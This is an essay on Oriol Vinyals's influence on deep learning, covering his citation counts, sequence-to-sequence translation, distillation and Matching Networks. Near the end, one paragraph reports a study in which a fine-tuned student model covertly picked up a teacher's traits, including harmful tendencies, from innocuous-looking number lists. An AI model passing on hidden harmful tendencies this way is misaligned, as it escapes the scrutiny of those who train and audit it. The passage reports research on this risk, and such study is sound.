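# Oriol Vinyals's influence on deep learning

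## Vinyals's career and citation record

Oriol Vinyals (born 1983 in Sabadell, Catalonia) is a machine learning researcher who worked at Google and its laboratory DeepMind from 2013 to August 2026. He co-wrote some of the most cited papers in deep learning, the branch of AI that trains neural networks with many layers, and helped lead Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. His individual contribution to the field is hard to judge because he did almost all of this work with other people, sometimes dozens.

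Vinyals studied mathematics and telecommunications engineering at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya in Barcelona, took a master's degree at the University of California, San Diego, and finished a PhD at Berkeley in 2013 under the speech researcher Nelson Morgan. Many of his early papers deal with speech, particularly working out who is talking when in a recorded meeting. He then joined Google Brain, the company's deep learning group, and later moved to DeepMind in London. There he was lead researcher of AlphaStar, an agent that reached Grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II, according to Google Research's *Oriol Vinyals*. He had once been the top-ranked StarCraft player in Spain, according to Innovators Under 35's *Oriol Vinyals*. He later became a technical lead of Gemini, alongside Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, and announced on 5 August 2026 that he was leaving. iSabadell's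 *El sabadellenc Oriol Vinyals i tres cervells més de l'IA de Google* (2026) gives his last post as vice-president of research at Google DeepMind. He founded the company Discovery Loop with Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le. Dean (2026) reports in *Our Seed Round* that it has since raised $1.2 billion.

MIT Technology Review put Vinyals on its 2016 list of innovators under 35, and his home university, UPC, made him an honorary doctor on 26 November 2025. UPC's *Honorary doctorates* confirms the date.

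A few terms recur throughout his work. A neural network is a program made of many simple arithmetic units, joined by connections whose strengths are adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights over many examples to improve the network's outputs. A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of a word, that a model handles as one unit. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token in a text, which lets it generate text. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare systems.

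One can judge Vinyals's influence by asking, for each idea he co-authored, whether people still use it, whether they trace it to his paper or someone else's, and whether other researchers had it earlier or at the same time. The last question matters because in a crowded field a paper can get the credit for something that would have appeared within months anyway. Citations are the easiest evidence to find, but they mainly show who gets the credit.

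### How many citations he has

Vinyals's citation count varies widely by source. A copy of his Google Scholar profile from April 2026 shows 302,738 citations and an h-index of 102, meaning that 102 of his papers have at least 102 citations each. TOPSCINET's *Vinyals, Oriol*, a profile in a commercial directory of scientists, lists about 107,000 citations and an h-index of 70 for 2026. Scinapse's *Oriol Vinyals*, a profile on an academic search engine, lists 60,100 citations and an h-index of 46. Rankless' *Oriol Vinyals*, which draws on the open database OpenAlex, shows 14,400 citations, and NLPExplorer's *Oriol Vinyals*, which covers only language-processing papers, shows 203.

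The source of the TOPSCINET ranking needs tracing because this is the ranking that separates out authorship. Its owner, DataMeta Lab, names no data source in TOPSCINET's *About Us*. But the columns match the six indicators that CityU Library in Hong Kong lists for the Stanford-Elsevier ranking: total citations, the h-index, a version of the h-index adjusted for co-authors, and citations to papers on which the researcher is sole author, sole or first author, and sole, first or last author. John Ioannidis at Stanford and his collaborators produce that ranking. *Updated science-wide author databases of standardized citation indicators* (Ioannidis, Boyack and Baas, 2020) describes an edition that takes its citations from Scopus, Elsevier's database of publications. So TOPSCINET's figures very probably come from Scopus through the Stanford-Elsevier ranking. The maintainers of the Stanford-Elsevier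 ranking decline, in their *Frequently Asked Questions*, to endorse any site that recasts their data.

If that is right, most of the gap between 107,000 and 302,738 comes from differences in which citing documents the databases accept. The *Frequently Asked Questions* point out that Google Scholar is far less selective than Scopus. It includes preprints, which are manuscripts that researchers post online without waiting for a journal or conference. Deep learning researchers rely heavily on preprints, and two of Vinyals's three most cited papers circulated mainly in that form. Self-citation explains almost none of the gap. Removing every citation from a paper that shares an author with the cited one lowers the TOPSCINET total by only 0.7%, from 107,377 to 106,624.

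The Rankless figure is low for other reasons. Rankless counts a citation only if the citing paper has been cited, which excludes much of the newest literature. It also seems to be missing papers. It lists 72 of his papers, while Scinapse lists 105, and the co-authors it names do not include Ilya Sutskever, Quoc Le or Geoffrey Hinton, with whom he wrote his two most cited works. Its total for his career is smaller than the 17,010 citations that an older list, Academic Influence's *Oriol Vinyals*, gives for one paper.

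Messy records also make citation counts less accurate. The Academic Influence list has the speech recognition paper *Listen, Attend and Spell* twice, once with 1,830 citations and once with 426. A split like this can lower an author's h-index, and it also lowers their total citations if one of the entries is credited to someone else. Sometimes the error starts in the citing paper. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) cite the paper on Google's TensorFlow software under the name "Ashish, A. M. A.", apparently a scramble of the names of its first two authors, Martín Abadi and Ashish Agarwal. Software that matches references to papers could easily miss this citation.

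The April Google Scholar figure is safer to use than the newer one in PrometheusRoot's *Oriol Vinyals*, a fan-style profile that was online by June 2026. The profile gives a total of over 335,000, which would mean more than 32,000 new citations in about two months. His total in the standardized ranking grew 29% between the 2025 and 2026 editions, and the same rate on Google Scholar would add roughly 15,000 in two months. Perhaps Google merged some records, or the April copy was already out of date.

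Vinyals is among the most cited people in the field by any of the larger counts. Ara's *Oriol Vinyals* (2025) places him in the world's top ten for AI but doesn't name the list. Scientific American reported that Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, was the first person to pass a million citations on Google Scholar; Vinyals has a bit under a third of that number. Yet the standardized ranking puts Vinyals only 995th of 517,648 researchers in artificial intelligence and image processing, largely because of how it treats authorship.

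### What authorship does to the total

The table lists his ten most cited works in the order of the Academic Influence list. The newest papers on that list date from 2022, so the counts are well below today's and are useful only for comparing papers. The last column shows each count divided by the number of authors.

| Work | Citations | Authors | His place | Citations per author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
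| Sequence-to-sequence learning (2014) | 17,010 | 3 | 2nd | 5,670 |
| Distillation (2015) | 11,818 | 3 | 2nd | 3,939 |
| TensorFlow, software for machine learning (2015) | 9,876 | 40 | 35th | 247 |
| AlphaFold, prediction of protein structures (2021) | 8,720 | 34 | 30th | 256 |
| WaveNet, generation of speech (2016) | 5,665 | 9 | 5th | 629 |
| Google's neural translation system (2016) | 5,457 | 31 | 28th | 176 |
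| Show and Tell, captions for images (2014) | 5,101 | 4 | 1st | 1,275 |
| Matching Networks, few-shot learning (2016) | 5,050 | 5 | 1st | 1,010 |
| Contrastive Predictive Coding, learning without labels (2018) | 5,001 | 3 | 3rd | 1,667 |
| DeCAF, reusable image features (2013) | 4,623 | 7 | 3rd | 660 |

Together these ten works have 78,321 citations. Dividing each work's citations equally among its authors gives Vinyals about 15,500, or a fifth. Sequence-to-sequence learning (training one network to turn an input sequence into an output sequence, each of any length) and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) account for 37% of the raw citations but 62% of his share. TensorFlow and AlphaFold, third and fourth by raw count, add almost nothing to his share.

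That seems about right for TensorFlow. *TensorFlow* (Abadi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2015) lists its forty authors alphabetically, so Vinyals's 35th place reflects only his surname. The paper describes a large piece of engineering, and its two corresponding authors are Jeff Dean and Rajat Monga. Researchers also tend to cite it because they used the software.

Jumper and colleagues state who did what on AlphaFold. They name Vinyals among the thirteen people who developed the network's architecture and training, and among the seven who gave technical advice and ideas. They do not name him among the four who conceived the project, the three who conceived its end-to-end approach or the two who led the research. He made a real technical contribution to a project that other people started and ran. Crediting him with all 8,720 citations, or with an equal share of one thirty-fourth, doesn't reflect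 his role very well.

The standardized ranking on TOPSCINET lists 106,624 citations for Vinyals in 2026, excluding self-citations. He is not the sole author of any paper in the record. The 22 papers on which he is first author have 19,597 citations, or 18% of the total. Adding the 24 on which he is last author, the position that usually goes to the senior researcher, brings the figure to 29,060, or 27%. The other 73% are citations of papers on which he is a middle author. Scinapse uses different data but shows a similar share, with 14,700 of its 60,100 citations, or 24%, going to papers it classes as "lead authored".

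In the 2020 edition, Vinyals had 14,003 citations and 22 first-author papers. His citation total has since grown more than sevenfold, but he has added no first-author papers, and his first-author share fell from 24% to 18%. Some of the growth comes from new citations to old papers. Still, the pattern fits a researcher who stopped writing his own papers and began directing or advising other people's.

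Vinyals's h-index is 70, or 18 when adjusted for co-authorship. The adjustment comes from the physicist Michael Schreiber, who proposed in *A modification of the h-index* (2008) that each paper should count as one divided by its number of authors. The method ranks papers by citations as usual and adds up these fractions going down the list. The adjusted index is the largest running sum that does not exceed the citation count of the paper at that point. For example, a researcher with four two-author papers cited 16 times each and four single-author papers cited 8 times each has an ordinary h-index of 8 but an adjusted one of 6, because the first four papers count as half each.

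When Schreiber applied this correction to his own record, his score fell from 28 to about 18.5, or two thirds of the original, whereas Vinyals's falls to about a quarter. At least 70 of Vinyals's papers count towards a total of only 18, so each contributes on average about a quarter of a paper or less, as if a typical paper had four or more authors. The correction is crude, and Schreiber defends it only as the fairest option when nobody knows how much each co-author contributed. He also warns against measuring scientific achievement by a single number.

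### Where the counts fail

Author order can understate Vinyals's contributions. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), his second most cited paper, has a footnote marking Hinton and Vinyals as equal contributors, but a count of his first-author papers would exclude it.

One can go further and argue that author order systematically undervalues senior people, who choose the problem, assemble the team and decide which approach to drop. Eduard Alarcón came close to saying this in his oration at the honorary doctorate. In UPC's *Oriol Vinyals, doctor honoris causa* (2025), he calls the recent achievements shared and emphasizes Vinyals's management and leadership of research groups. An oration is meant to praise, so it is weak evidence about any particular project. But the general point is sound, and counting last-author papers does not resolve it, since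 that adds only nine percentage points. Citation indexes cannot show whether Vinyals's direction shaped the papers on which he is a middle author or whether he did little on some of them. Only testimony and contribution statements like AlphaFold's can settle that.

Citations also do not show who first had an idea or whether the citing authors used it. Hinton and colleagues credit Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version of distillation, but anyone who cites only the 2015 paper still adds to its count. A citation may be one of a dozen in a background paragraph, and engineers who use a method every day may have stopped citing anyone for it.

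Citation counts are least informative for his last years at Google. The company has published technical reports on Gemini with very long author lists, but it did not publish many of its decisions about what to train and how, so outside researchers could not read or cite them.

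## Sequence-to-sequence learning and distillation in later systems

Vinyals's two most cited papers are "Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks" (September 2014) and "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" (March 2015). Other researchers soon replaced most of the methods used in the first. The second introduced the word "distillation", which now often refers to techniques the paper did not use.

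### Translation with two networks

In 2014 neural networks worked well on problems with a fixed-size input and output, such as labelling an image, but sentences vary in length and a translation rarely has the same number of words as the original. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le handled these varying lengths with two LSTMs in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014). An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a network that takes in a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal state at each step. Learned gates control how much of the old state is kept, which helps the network retain information over long sequences.

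The first LSTM, the encoder, takes in the English sentence word by word. Its state after the last word, a list of 8,000 numbers, is all that the second LSTM, the decoder, receives. The decoder computes a probability for each of the 80,000 French words in its vocabulary, the system picks one, and that word becomes the decoder's next input. This continues until an end-of-sentence marker comes out. If x is the English sentence, v its list of numbers and y_t the French word at position t, the probability of a whole translation is

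$$p(y_1,\dots,y_{T'} \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T'} p(y_t \mid v, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Suppose the decoder gives "le" a probability of 0.6, then "chat" 0.5, then "dort" 0.4, then the end marker 0.9. The translation "le chat dort" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9, or about 0.11. Training adjusts both networks together to raise the probability of the human translations in 12 million sentence pairs.

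Earlier statistical language models typically split the probability of a sentence into the same kind of product, with each word depending on the words before it, as Gundersen (2025) explains in *A History of Large Language Models*. The 2014 formula added v, which makes every French word depend on the English sentence as well.

The team tested the system on a public English-French test set and scored it with BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of words it shares with a human one.

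| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| One LSTM pair, English in normal order | 26.2 |
| One LSTM pair, English reversed | 30.6 |
| Phrase-based system | 33.3 |
| Five LSTM pairs combined, English reversed | 34.8 |
| Phrase-based system's candidates, rescored by the five | 36.5 |
| Best earlier result | 37.0 |

The result usually cited is the neural system's 34.8 to 33.3 win over a phrase-based system, the standard technology of the time, which stitches together stored translations of short phrases. That win took five networks, and a single one lost by almost three points. Even when the LSTMs helped the phrase-based system choose among its 1,000 best candidates for each sentence, the best earlier system still scored higher. However, the neural system lost points whenever the human translation used a word outside its vocabulary, and the team had done little tuning. The result was good evidence that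 the approach could work, at a time when many people would have doubted it.

Reversing the order of the English words raised the score by more than four points, about as much as using five networks instead of one. The network received "c b a" instead of "a b c" and still had to produce the French in normal order. This puts the first English words next to the first French ones, which makes the early stage of learning easier, although the average distance between matching words stays the same. Sutskever and colleagues say they have no complete explanation for the gain. Reversal presumably helps less when the two languages order their words very differently.

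### What later systems kept

The single vector was the weak point, since a fifty-word sentence got the same 8,000 numbers as a five-word one. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal had already posted a remedy, called attention, in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014). Their encoder keeps a separate vector for every input word. Before each output word, the decoder scores all of these vectors for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weighted average. Sutskever and colleagues list the Montreal model at 28.5 BLEU. The fair comparison is with their own single network at 30.6, not their best result of 34.8, and the Montreal group also used a much smaller vocabulary.

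Google moved Translate to neural networks in 2016, making it the first big product to come out of sequence-to-sequence learning. The new system had LSTM layers in an encoder and a decoder, and it already included the other group's fix, attention, between them. In 2017 *Attention Is All You Need*, by eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the Transformer. It drops the LSTM and uses attention within each sentence as well as between the source sentence and its translation. Because a Transformer can process all the words of a training sentence at once, it makes far better use of parallel chips. It reached 41.8 BLEU on the same English-French test.

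The original Transformer still had an encoder and a decoder. Most language models since have only the decoder. The prompt and the answer form one sequence, and one network predicts each next token. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) traces the switch to the success of OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020. Decoder-only models still use the product formula, with the prompt in place of the English sentence, but not the LSTMs, the single vector, the reversed input or the separate encoder.

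Sutskever took much the same view when the paper won a Test of Time award at the NeurIPS machine learning conference. The award usually goes to one paper from ten years earlier, but that year NeurIPS (2024) honoured two. In his talk, Sutskever reduced the 2014 work to three things: a model that generates text one token at a time, a large network and a large dataset. He thought these had held up, but he was dismissive of the LSTM and of the way the team had spread the network's layers over several chips. He isn't a neutral judge of his own paper, but the later history supports his view. Credit is still hard to assign, because the first of the three is older than the paper and the other two are a bet on scale that several groups were making.

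In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (2025), Zhang, Cheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the field dropped the encoder for weak reasons, mostly because the GPT models succeeded and not because encoder-decoder models had failed. They trained both kinds of model from scratch at sizes from 150 million to 8 billion parameters, and both improved at similar rates with size. The decoder-only models performed better for a given amount of training computation and, before fine-tuning, were much better at learning from examples in a prompt. One likely reason is that the decoder-only models learned from predicting every token, whereas the encoder-decoder models used half of each text as input and learned to predict only the other half. After instruction tuning, the encoder-decoder models caught up, and they needed less computation to run.

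Converting an existing model into an encoder-decoder takes less compute than training one from scratch. *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (2025) reports that encoder-decoders made from Google's open Gemma 2 models clearly beat the originals after instruction training. Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025) did the same with Gemma 3 in *T5Gemma 2*. Their largest model averaged 62.5 on tests with long inputs, against 50.1 for its Gemma 3 counterpart, and 63.1 against 60.9 on science and code. It scored lower on one of the two tests with the very longest inputs, with 39.5 against 46.9. The comparison isn't quite like-for-like, because the converted model has roughly twice the parameters, though each token passes through only half of them, and it had about 2 trillion tokens of training on top of what Gemma 3 had.

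The newest evidence on separate encoders comes from diffusion language models, which fill in several masked tokens at a time instead of working strictly left to right. They need several times as much training compute as ordinary language models to perform equally well. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that a separate encoder lowers the multiple from 5.9 to 4.6 when the model works in blocks of eight tokens. Almost all large diffusion language models nevertheless use a single decoder.

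These results are decent evidence that the field abandoned the two-part design too early. They don't yet show that it would perform better at the scale of the leading models, since the Gemma experiments stop at 9 billion parameters in each half.

### Who had the idea first

Sutskever and colleagues credit Nal Kalchbrenner and Phil Blunsom with first mapping a whole sentence to a vector and then back to a sentence, in 2013, though their encoder lost the order of the words. In June 2014, Cho and colleagues in Montreal posted a paper with "Encoder-Decoder" in its title. They used a network similar to an LSTM for both the encoder and the decoder, mainly to score phrases for a conventional translation system. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio posted their attention model, which translated directly, at the start of September, days before Sutskever and colleagues posted their paper.

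Bahdanau recalled, in an email that the researcher Andrej Karpathy published in 2024, that he had doubted from the start that one could cram a sentence into a single vector. That doubt led him to attention. The group whose work was closest to Google's had thus independently built a direct neural translator and had already overcome the main weakness of Google's design. Without the Google paper, the field would probably have had sequence-to-sequence learning in the same month, but it would have lacked a demonstration that a large, plain network could beat a phrase-based system on a big public test. That demonstration may have mattered a lot inside Google.

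Tomáš Mikolov, who pioneered language models built on recurrent networks (the family that includes LSTMs) and worked at Google Brain until 2014, has complained that he was not credited. In a Facebook post in December 2023, after his work on word vectors won a Test of Time award, he wrote that he had thought of training a language model on pairs of sentences and having it generate the second from the first. He says that he had the idea before he joined Google, that he discussed it there with Sutskever and Le, and that they then "forgot to mention" him in their paper's acknowledgements.

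Mikolov is not among the eleven people named in the acknowledgements, but the paper does cite his doctoral thesis and his 2010 work on language models. He had also written a paper on translation with Le and Sutskever in 2013, so the conversations he describes quite likely took place, but we have only his account, given nine years later, of what was said. He says his version worked on short sentences but struggled with long ones, which the 2014 team handled well. Mikolov names Sutskever and Le, not Vinyals, so even if he is right in every detail, the charge hardly concerns Vinyals. It would still mean that less of the original idea could belong to any of the three authors.

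*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* does not state who did what, so Vinyals's own contribution is easier to see in the work that followed. Within about a year he was first author of papers that applied the same method to grammatical parsing (*Grammar as a Foreign Language*), image captioning (*Show and Tell*) and conversation (*A Neural Conversational Model*). He was also first author of *Pointer Networks* (2015), which changed the decoder to output positions in the input instead of words from a fixed vocabulary, so that it could handle problems such as ordering a set of cities into a short route. Other people were working on captioning at the same time. Treating almost any task as turning one sequence into another is now normal, and Vinyals promoted that view early and applied it to several kinds of problem.

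### Distillation as the 2015 paper described it

Averaging the predictions of several networks usually works better than using any one of them, but running them all for every user takes a lot of computation. Hinton and colleagues wanted to keep most of the benefit in one small network, the student. They trained it on soft targets, the full set of probabilities that a large model or group of models, the teacher, assigns to the possible answers.

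The wrong answers in that set carry information. A teacher that sees a handwritten 2 may consider it a little like a 3 and hardly at all like a 7, and for another 2 it may be the other way round. But a good teacher is so confident that these probabilities are close to zero and barely affect training. The remedy is a temperature, T, in the softmax, the formula that turns a network's raw scores z into probabilities q:

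$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

If the teacher's scores are 6 for "2", 3 for "3" and 0 for "7", the probabilities at the normal temperature of 1 are about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002. At a temperature of 3 they are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The higher temperature keeps the same order but gives the student a usable signal about the wrong answers. The student trains at this temperature and goes back to 1 afterwards. Where the correct answers are known, it also trains on those, usually with a much lower weight.

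In the first experiment, the teacher made 67 errors on a standard test of handwritten digits. A smaller network made 146 errors with ordinary training, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's soft targets at a temperature of 20. This closed about nine tenths of the gap with the teacher.

The team then removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test. Most of the errors came from a single number, the network's built-in bias against answering "3", which was far too strong. After the team corrected that number, the student got 98.6% of the threes right. This shows that the student had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's outputs for other digits. However, the team chose the correction that worked best on the test set, so someone without labelled threes would have had to find it another way.

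The speech experiment was closer to real use. The team trained ten copies of a slightly outdated version of the network behind Android voice search on about 2,000 hours of English. One network classified 58.9% of short slices of sound correctly, the ten together 61.1%, and a single network distilled from the ten 60.8%. The distilled network got 10.7% of words wrong, compared with 10.9% for one of the original networks, and the ten together did no better.

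Rich Caruana's group had done much of this already. Cristian Bucilă, Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil trained small models to imitate large collections of models in *Model Compression* (2006), and Jimmy Ba and Caruana later trained shallow networks to match the raw scores of deep ones. Hinton and colleagues prove that their own method becomes equivalent to matching raw scores at very high temperatures, provided the scores for each example are shifted to average zero. So the technical novelty was the adjustable temperature. For students of reasonable size, any temperature above 8 worked about equally well, but for a tiny student with 30 units in each layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 were clearly better.

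NeurIPS rejected the paper, which a reviewer might understandably have found thin given such close forerunners. The paper gave the technique a name and a simple explanation, and both caught on quickly. *Distilling Model Knowledge*, a thesis from October 2015, already credits Hinton and colleagues with the term and applies it to the earlier work. Vinyals has a stronger claim to credit for distillation than for sequence-to-sequence learning, since he was an equal contributor with Hinton, but the credit is for improving someone else's idea.

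### What people now call distillation

Google still uses distillation in roughly the 2015 sense. According to its technical report, Gemma 3 learned from a teacher model's probabilities for a sample of 256 possible tokens at each position, because storing probabilities for the whole vocabulary would take too much space. The Gemini 2.5 report describes a similar shortcut for the smaller models in that family. These uses are important, but they are weak evidence of how widely the idea spread, because all three of the 2015 paper's authors worked at Google and Vinyals helped lead Gemini.

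Distillation also does not always improve results. *T5Gemma 2* reports scores of 40.2 with a teacher's probabilities and 39.8 without them for one model size, and 30.5 with and 30.6 without for a smaller one. The team dropped the teacher from that stage of training because loading its data added too much overhead.

Distillation often means training a student model on text that the teacher model wrote. Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush did this for translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), which in effect combines Vinyals's papers on sequence-to-sequence learning and distillation. The student is trained on one chosen token at each position, without the teacher's probabilities for the others. In the terms of the 2015 distillation paper, these are hard targets, and the student's training doesn't use a temperature. The method gives the student less information, but it is more convenient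 because it doesn't require access to the teacher's internals and the two models can have different vocabularies.

The Chinese company DeepSeek made this version famous in January 2025. It fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 worked answers, most of them produced by its reasoning model R1. According to the R1 report, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained by trial and error solved 47%. This is strong evidence for learning from a better model's output, but weaker evidence for the 2015 paper, because DeepSeek did not use soft targets.

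The United States and China are in dispute over the same version of distillation. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, reports that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. The practice is indeed common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. It is unclear how much distillation has helped the Chinese companies. One American official told Reuters it was the main reason their models had caught up as far as they had, while two people who know the Chinese developers called it one of several causes.

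A student can also learn things from text that no reader would find in it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on them. That copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies passed on in a similar way. As with the missing threes of 2015, the student learned about something absent from its training examples. But the effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student started from different base models, so a Chinese company's own model, trained on Claude's or ChatGPT's answers, would probably not pick up hidden traits this way.

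## Few-shot benchmarks and StarCraft agents in later research

Vinyals was first author of the main papers on Matching Networks, a method for learning from a handful of examples, and on AlphaStar, the StarCraft agent. Researchers kept using the benchmark introduced with Matching Networks but came to doubt the method. AlphaStar's training looks a lot like how companies now train chatbots, though they probably didn't get the approach from AlphaStar.

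### Matching Networks

An ordinary image classifier needs many labelled pictures of every category, while few-shot learning means learning a new category or task from a handful of examples. In *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016), Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues built a network that does this without changing its weights. It compares a new image with the few labelled ones and takes a weighted vote of their labels.

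The network first turns every image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. It then computes the cosine similarity c between the new image x and each labelled image x_i, which runs from −1 to 1. A softmax turns these similarities into voting weights:

$$a(x, x_i) = \frac{\exp c(x, x_i)}{\sum_j \exp c(x, x_j)}$$

Suppose the network has one labelled picture each of a fox, a boat and a piano, and the new image's similarities to them are 0.8, 0.2 and −0.1. The exponentials are about 2.23, 1.22 and 0.90, so the network gives "fox" 51%, "boat" 28% and "piano" 21%. If a category had several pictures, the network would add their weights together.

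Because cosine similarity can't exceed 1, the formula gives even a perfect match among three categories at most 79% of the vote. Multiplying the similarities by 10 before the softmax would give the fox over 99%. Chen, Wang and colleagues made a similar correction in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (2019) and got better results from Matching Networks than earlier reruns had.

The training method was at least as influential as the formula. Vinyals and his co-authors argued that "test and train conditions must match", so they trained the network on a long series of small tests called episodes. Each episode draws a few categories at random, typically five, with a few labelled images of each. The network has to label further images from the same categories, and its errors determine how the weights change. The next episode uses different categories, so the network has to learn to compare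 images rather than memorize categories. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn. Vinyals and his co-authors credited the general approach to an earlier system by Adam Santoro and colleagues, and described their training objective as very similar to that of Neighbourhood Component Analysis (NCA), a method from 2004.

### The miniImageNet benchmark

ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, was too big for quick experiments, so the team made miniImageNet, which has 100 categories of 600 images, each 84 by 84 pixels. They trained on 80 categories and tested on the other 20. The table compares their main results with those of the best competing method they tried. The network had to choose among five categories except where noted.

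| Test | Labelled images per category | Best competitor | Matching Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (Omniglot) | 1 | 97.3% | 98.1% |
| Omniglot, 20 categories | 1 | 88.1% | 93.8% |
| miniImageNet | 1 | 38.4% | 46.6% |
| miniImageNet | 5 | 52.2% | 60.0% |
| Full ImageNet, random categories | 1 | 87.6% | 93.2% |
| Full ImageNet, dog breeds | 1 | 59.8% | 58.8% |

On dog breeds, the network did slightly worse than a method using an ordinary classifier's features. Its training episodes mixed categories at random, so it rarely had to tell similar things apart. Vinyals and colleagues suggested drawing each episode from similar categories but left that for later work.

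Most later papers use Sachin Ravi and Hugo Larochelle's version of miniImageNet instead of the original. Ravi and Larochelle drew their own 100 categories because the original list was not yet public, and divided them into 64 for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing. The original 80/20 division had no validation categories, which let researchers tune a method without looking at the test. Later researchers kept using the new version so that their results would be comparable. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017), which replaced the individual votes with a comparison to each category's average, adopted it to compare directly with the leading methods. Even *Meta-Learning with Latent Embedding Optimization* (2018), which Vinyals co-wrote, uses it. As a result, many later tables list Matching Networks' one-example accuracy as 43.6%, Ravi and Larochelle's figure, rather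 than the original paper's 46.6%.

The benchmark caught on fast. In slides for a conference talk, Vinyals (2017) could already show a table of other groups' progress on it.

### Whether episodes help

Chen and colleagues tested the obvious alternative of training a network in the ordinary way to classify all the training categories at once, then freezing it and fitting a simple classifier to the few examples of each new category. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) did much the same with a deeper network in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*. The table shows accuracy on Ravi and Larochelle's miniImageNet. Only rows with the same network are comparable.

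| Network | Training | 1 example | 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | Matching Networks, with episodes | 48.1% | 63.5% |
| 4 layers | Ordinary, then a cosine classifier | 48.2% | 66.4% |
| 12 layers | Matching Networks, best choice of episodes | 60.8% | 73.8% |
| 12 layers | NCA, no episodes | 62.6% | 78.3% |
| 12 layers | Ordinary, then a linear classifier | 62.0% | 79.6% |
| 12 layers | The same, with distillation | 64.8% | 82.1% |

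Episodic training did have some benefit. With the four-layer network and one example per class, Matching Networks beat a plain linear classifier by six points, and ordinary training matched them only when the classifier used cosine similarity. But Chen and colleagues also trained deeper networks on miniImageNet and tested them on bird species, with five examples of each. The plain linear classifier got 65.6% and Matching Networks got 53.1%. This is probably the most damaging result, because people usually want to use few-shot learning on data unlike the training data. It is also consistent with the 2016 failure on dog breeds.

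The two NCA and Matching Networks rows for the deeper network come from *On Episodes, Prototypical Networks, and Few-Shot Learning* (2020), in which Laenen and Bertinetto also explain why episodes reduce accuracy. An episode divides its images into labelled examples and test questions, and the network learns only from comparisons between the two groups. With 20 categories, each with 5 examples and 15 questions, an episode uses only 1,500 of the 3,800 same-category pairs in the batch. When Laenen and Bertinetto trained NCA on a random sample of its pairs, it did about as well as an episodic method that used the same number. With the same modern network, NCA outperformed Matching Networks, although it was the older method and the 2016 team had expected to beat it.

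Tian and colleagues gained about their last three points from distillation, using a student the same size as its teacher. Distillation was one of Vinyals's ideas, and here it helped to outperform another of them. He also co-wrote some of the criticism. With Aniruddh Raghu, Maithra Raghu and Samy Bengio, he found that MAML, a popular meta-learning method, works mainly by reusing good features rather than by learning each new task quickly.

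Researchers still use episodes, at least for testing. In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* (2023), Luo, Wu and colleagues found that researchers can choose the training method and the method of adapting to new categories separately, which removes the main argument for making training resemble the test. But *On the Limits of Multi-modal Meta-Learning with Auxiliary Task Modulation* (2024) trains on episodes and builds on Prototypical Networks as a good, simple baseline.

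### From episodes to prompts

Few-shot learning now usually means putting examples of a task in a language model's prompt and letting the model continue the pattern, without changing its weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) called this in-context learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3. They usually used between 10 and 100 examples. On a trivia test, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with as many examples as would fit in the prompt.

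GPT-3's few-shot learning resembles that of Matching Networks, since both systems adapt to a few examples without retraining. Brown and colleagues cite the 2016 paper, along with one from 2001, and call their few-shot learning "related to" the earlier kind, but they take their method from GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model. GPT-3 learned to use examples without specially built episodes because web text is full of lists, translations and other repeated patterns, and because the model was very large.

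The 2016 paper also contains a small test of the two approaches on language. Matching Networks were given a sentence with a missing word and had to pick which of five other incomplete sentences was missing the same word. They were right 32.4% of the time with one example per word and 38.2% with three, compared with 20% for guessing. An ordinary language model that had seen all the words in training scored 72.8%. Vinyals and colleagues say it had an unfair advantage, but its much higher score was a hint that few-shot learning in language would come from language models.

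GPT-3 therefore reached the same goal by a different method, and Matching Networks deserve only a little credit for it. They deserve more for Frozen, a 2021 DeepMind system whose paper Vinyals co-wrote. The team trained an image encoder to supply input to a language model whose weights stayed fixed, so that a prompt could mix pictures and words. One of the team's tests posed the 2016 miniImageNet task as a prompt, giving the categories made-up names such as "dax" and "blicket" and asking the model to use them after a few examples. Frozen was a proof of concept and did not come close to the best specialized systems.

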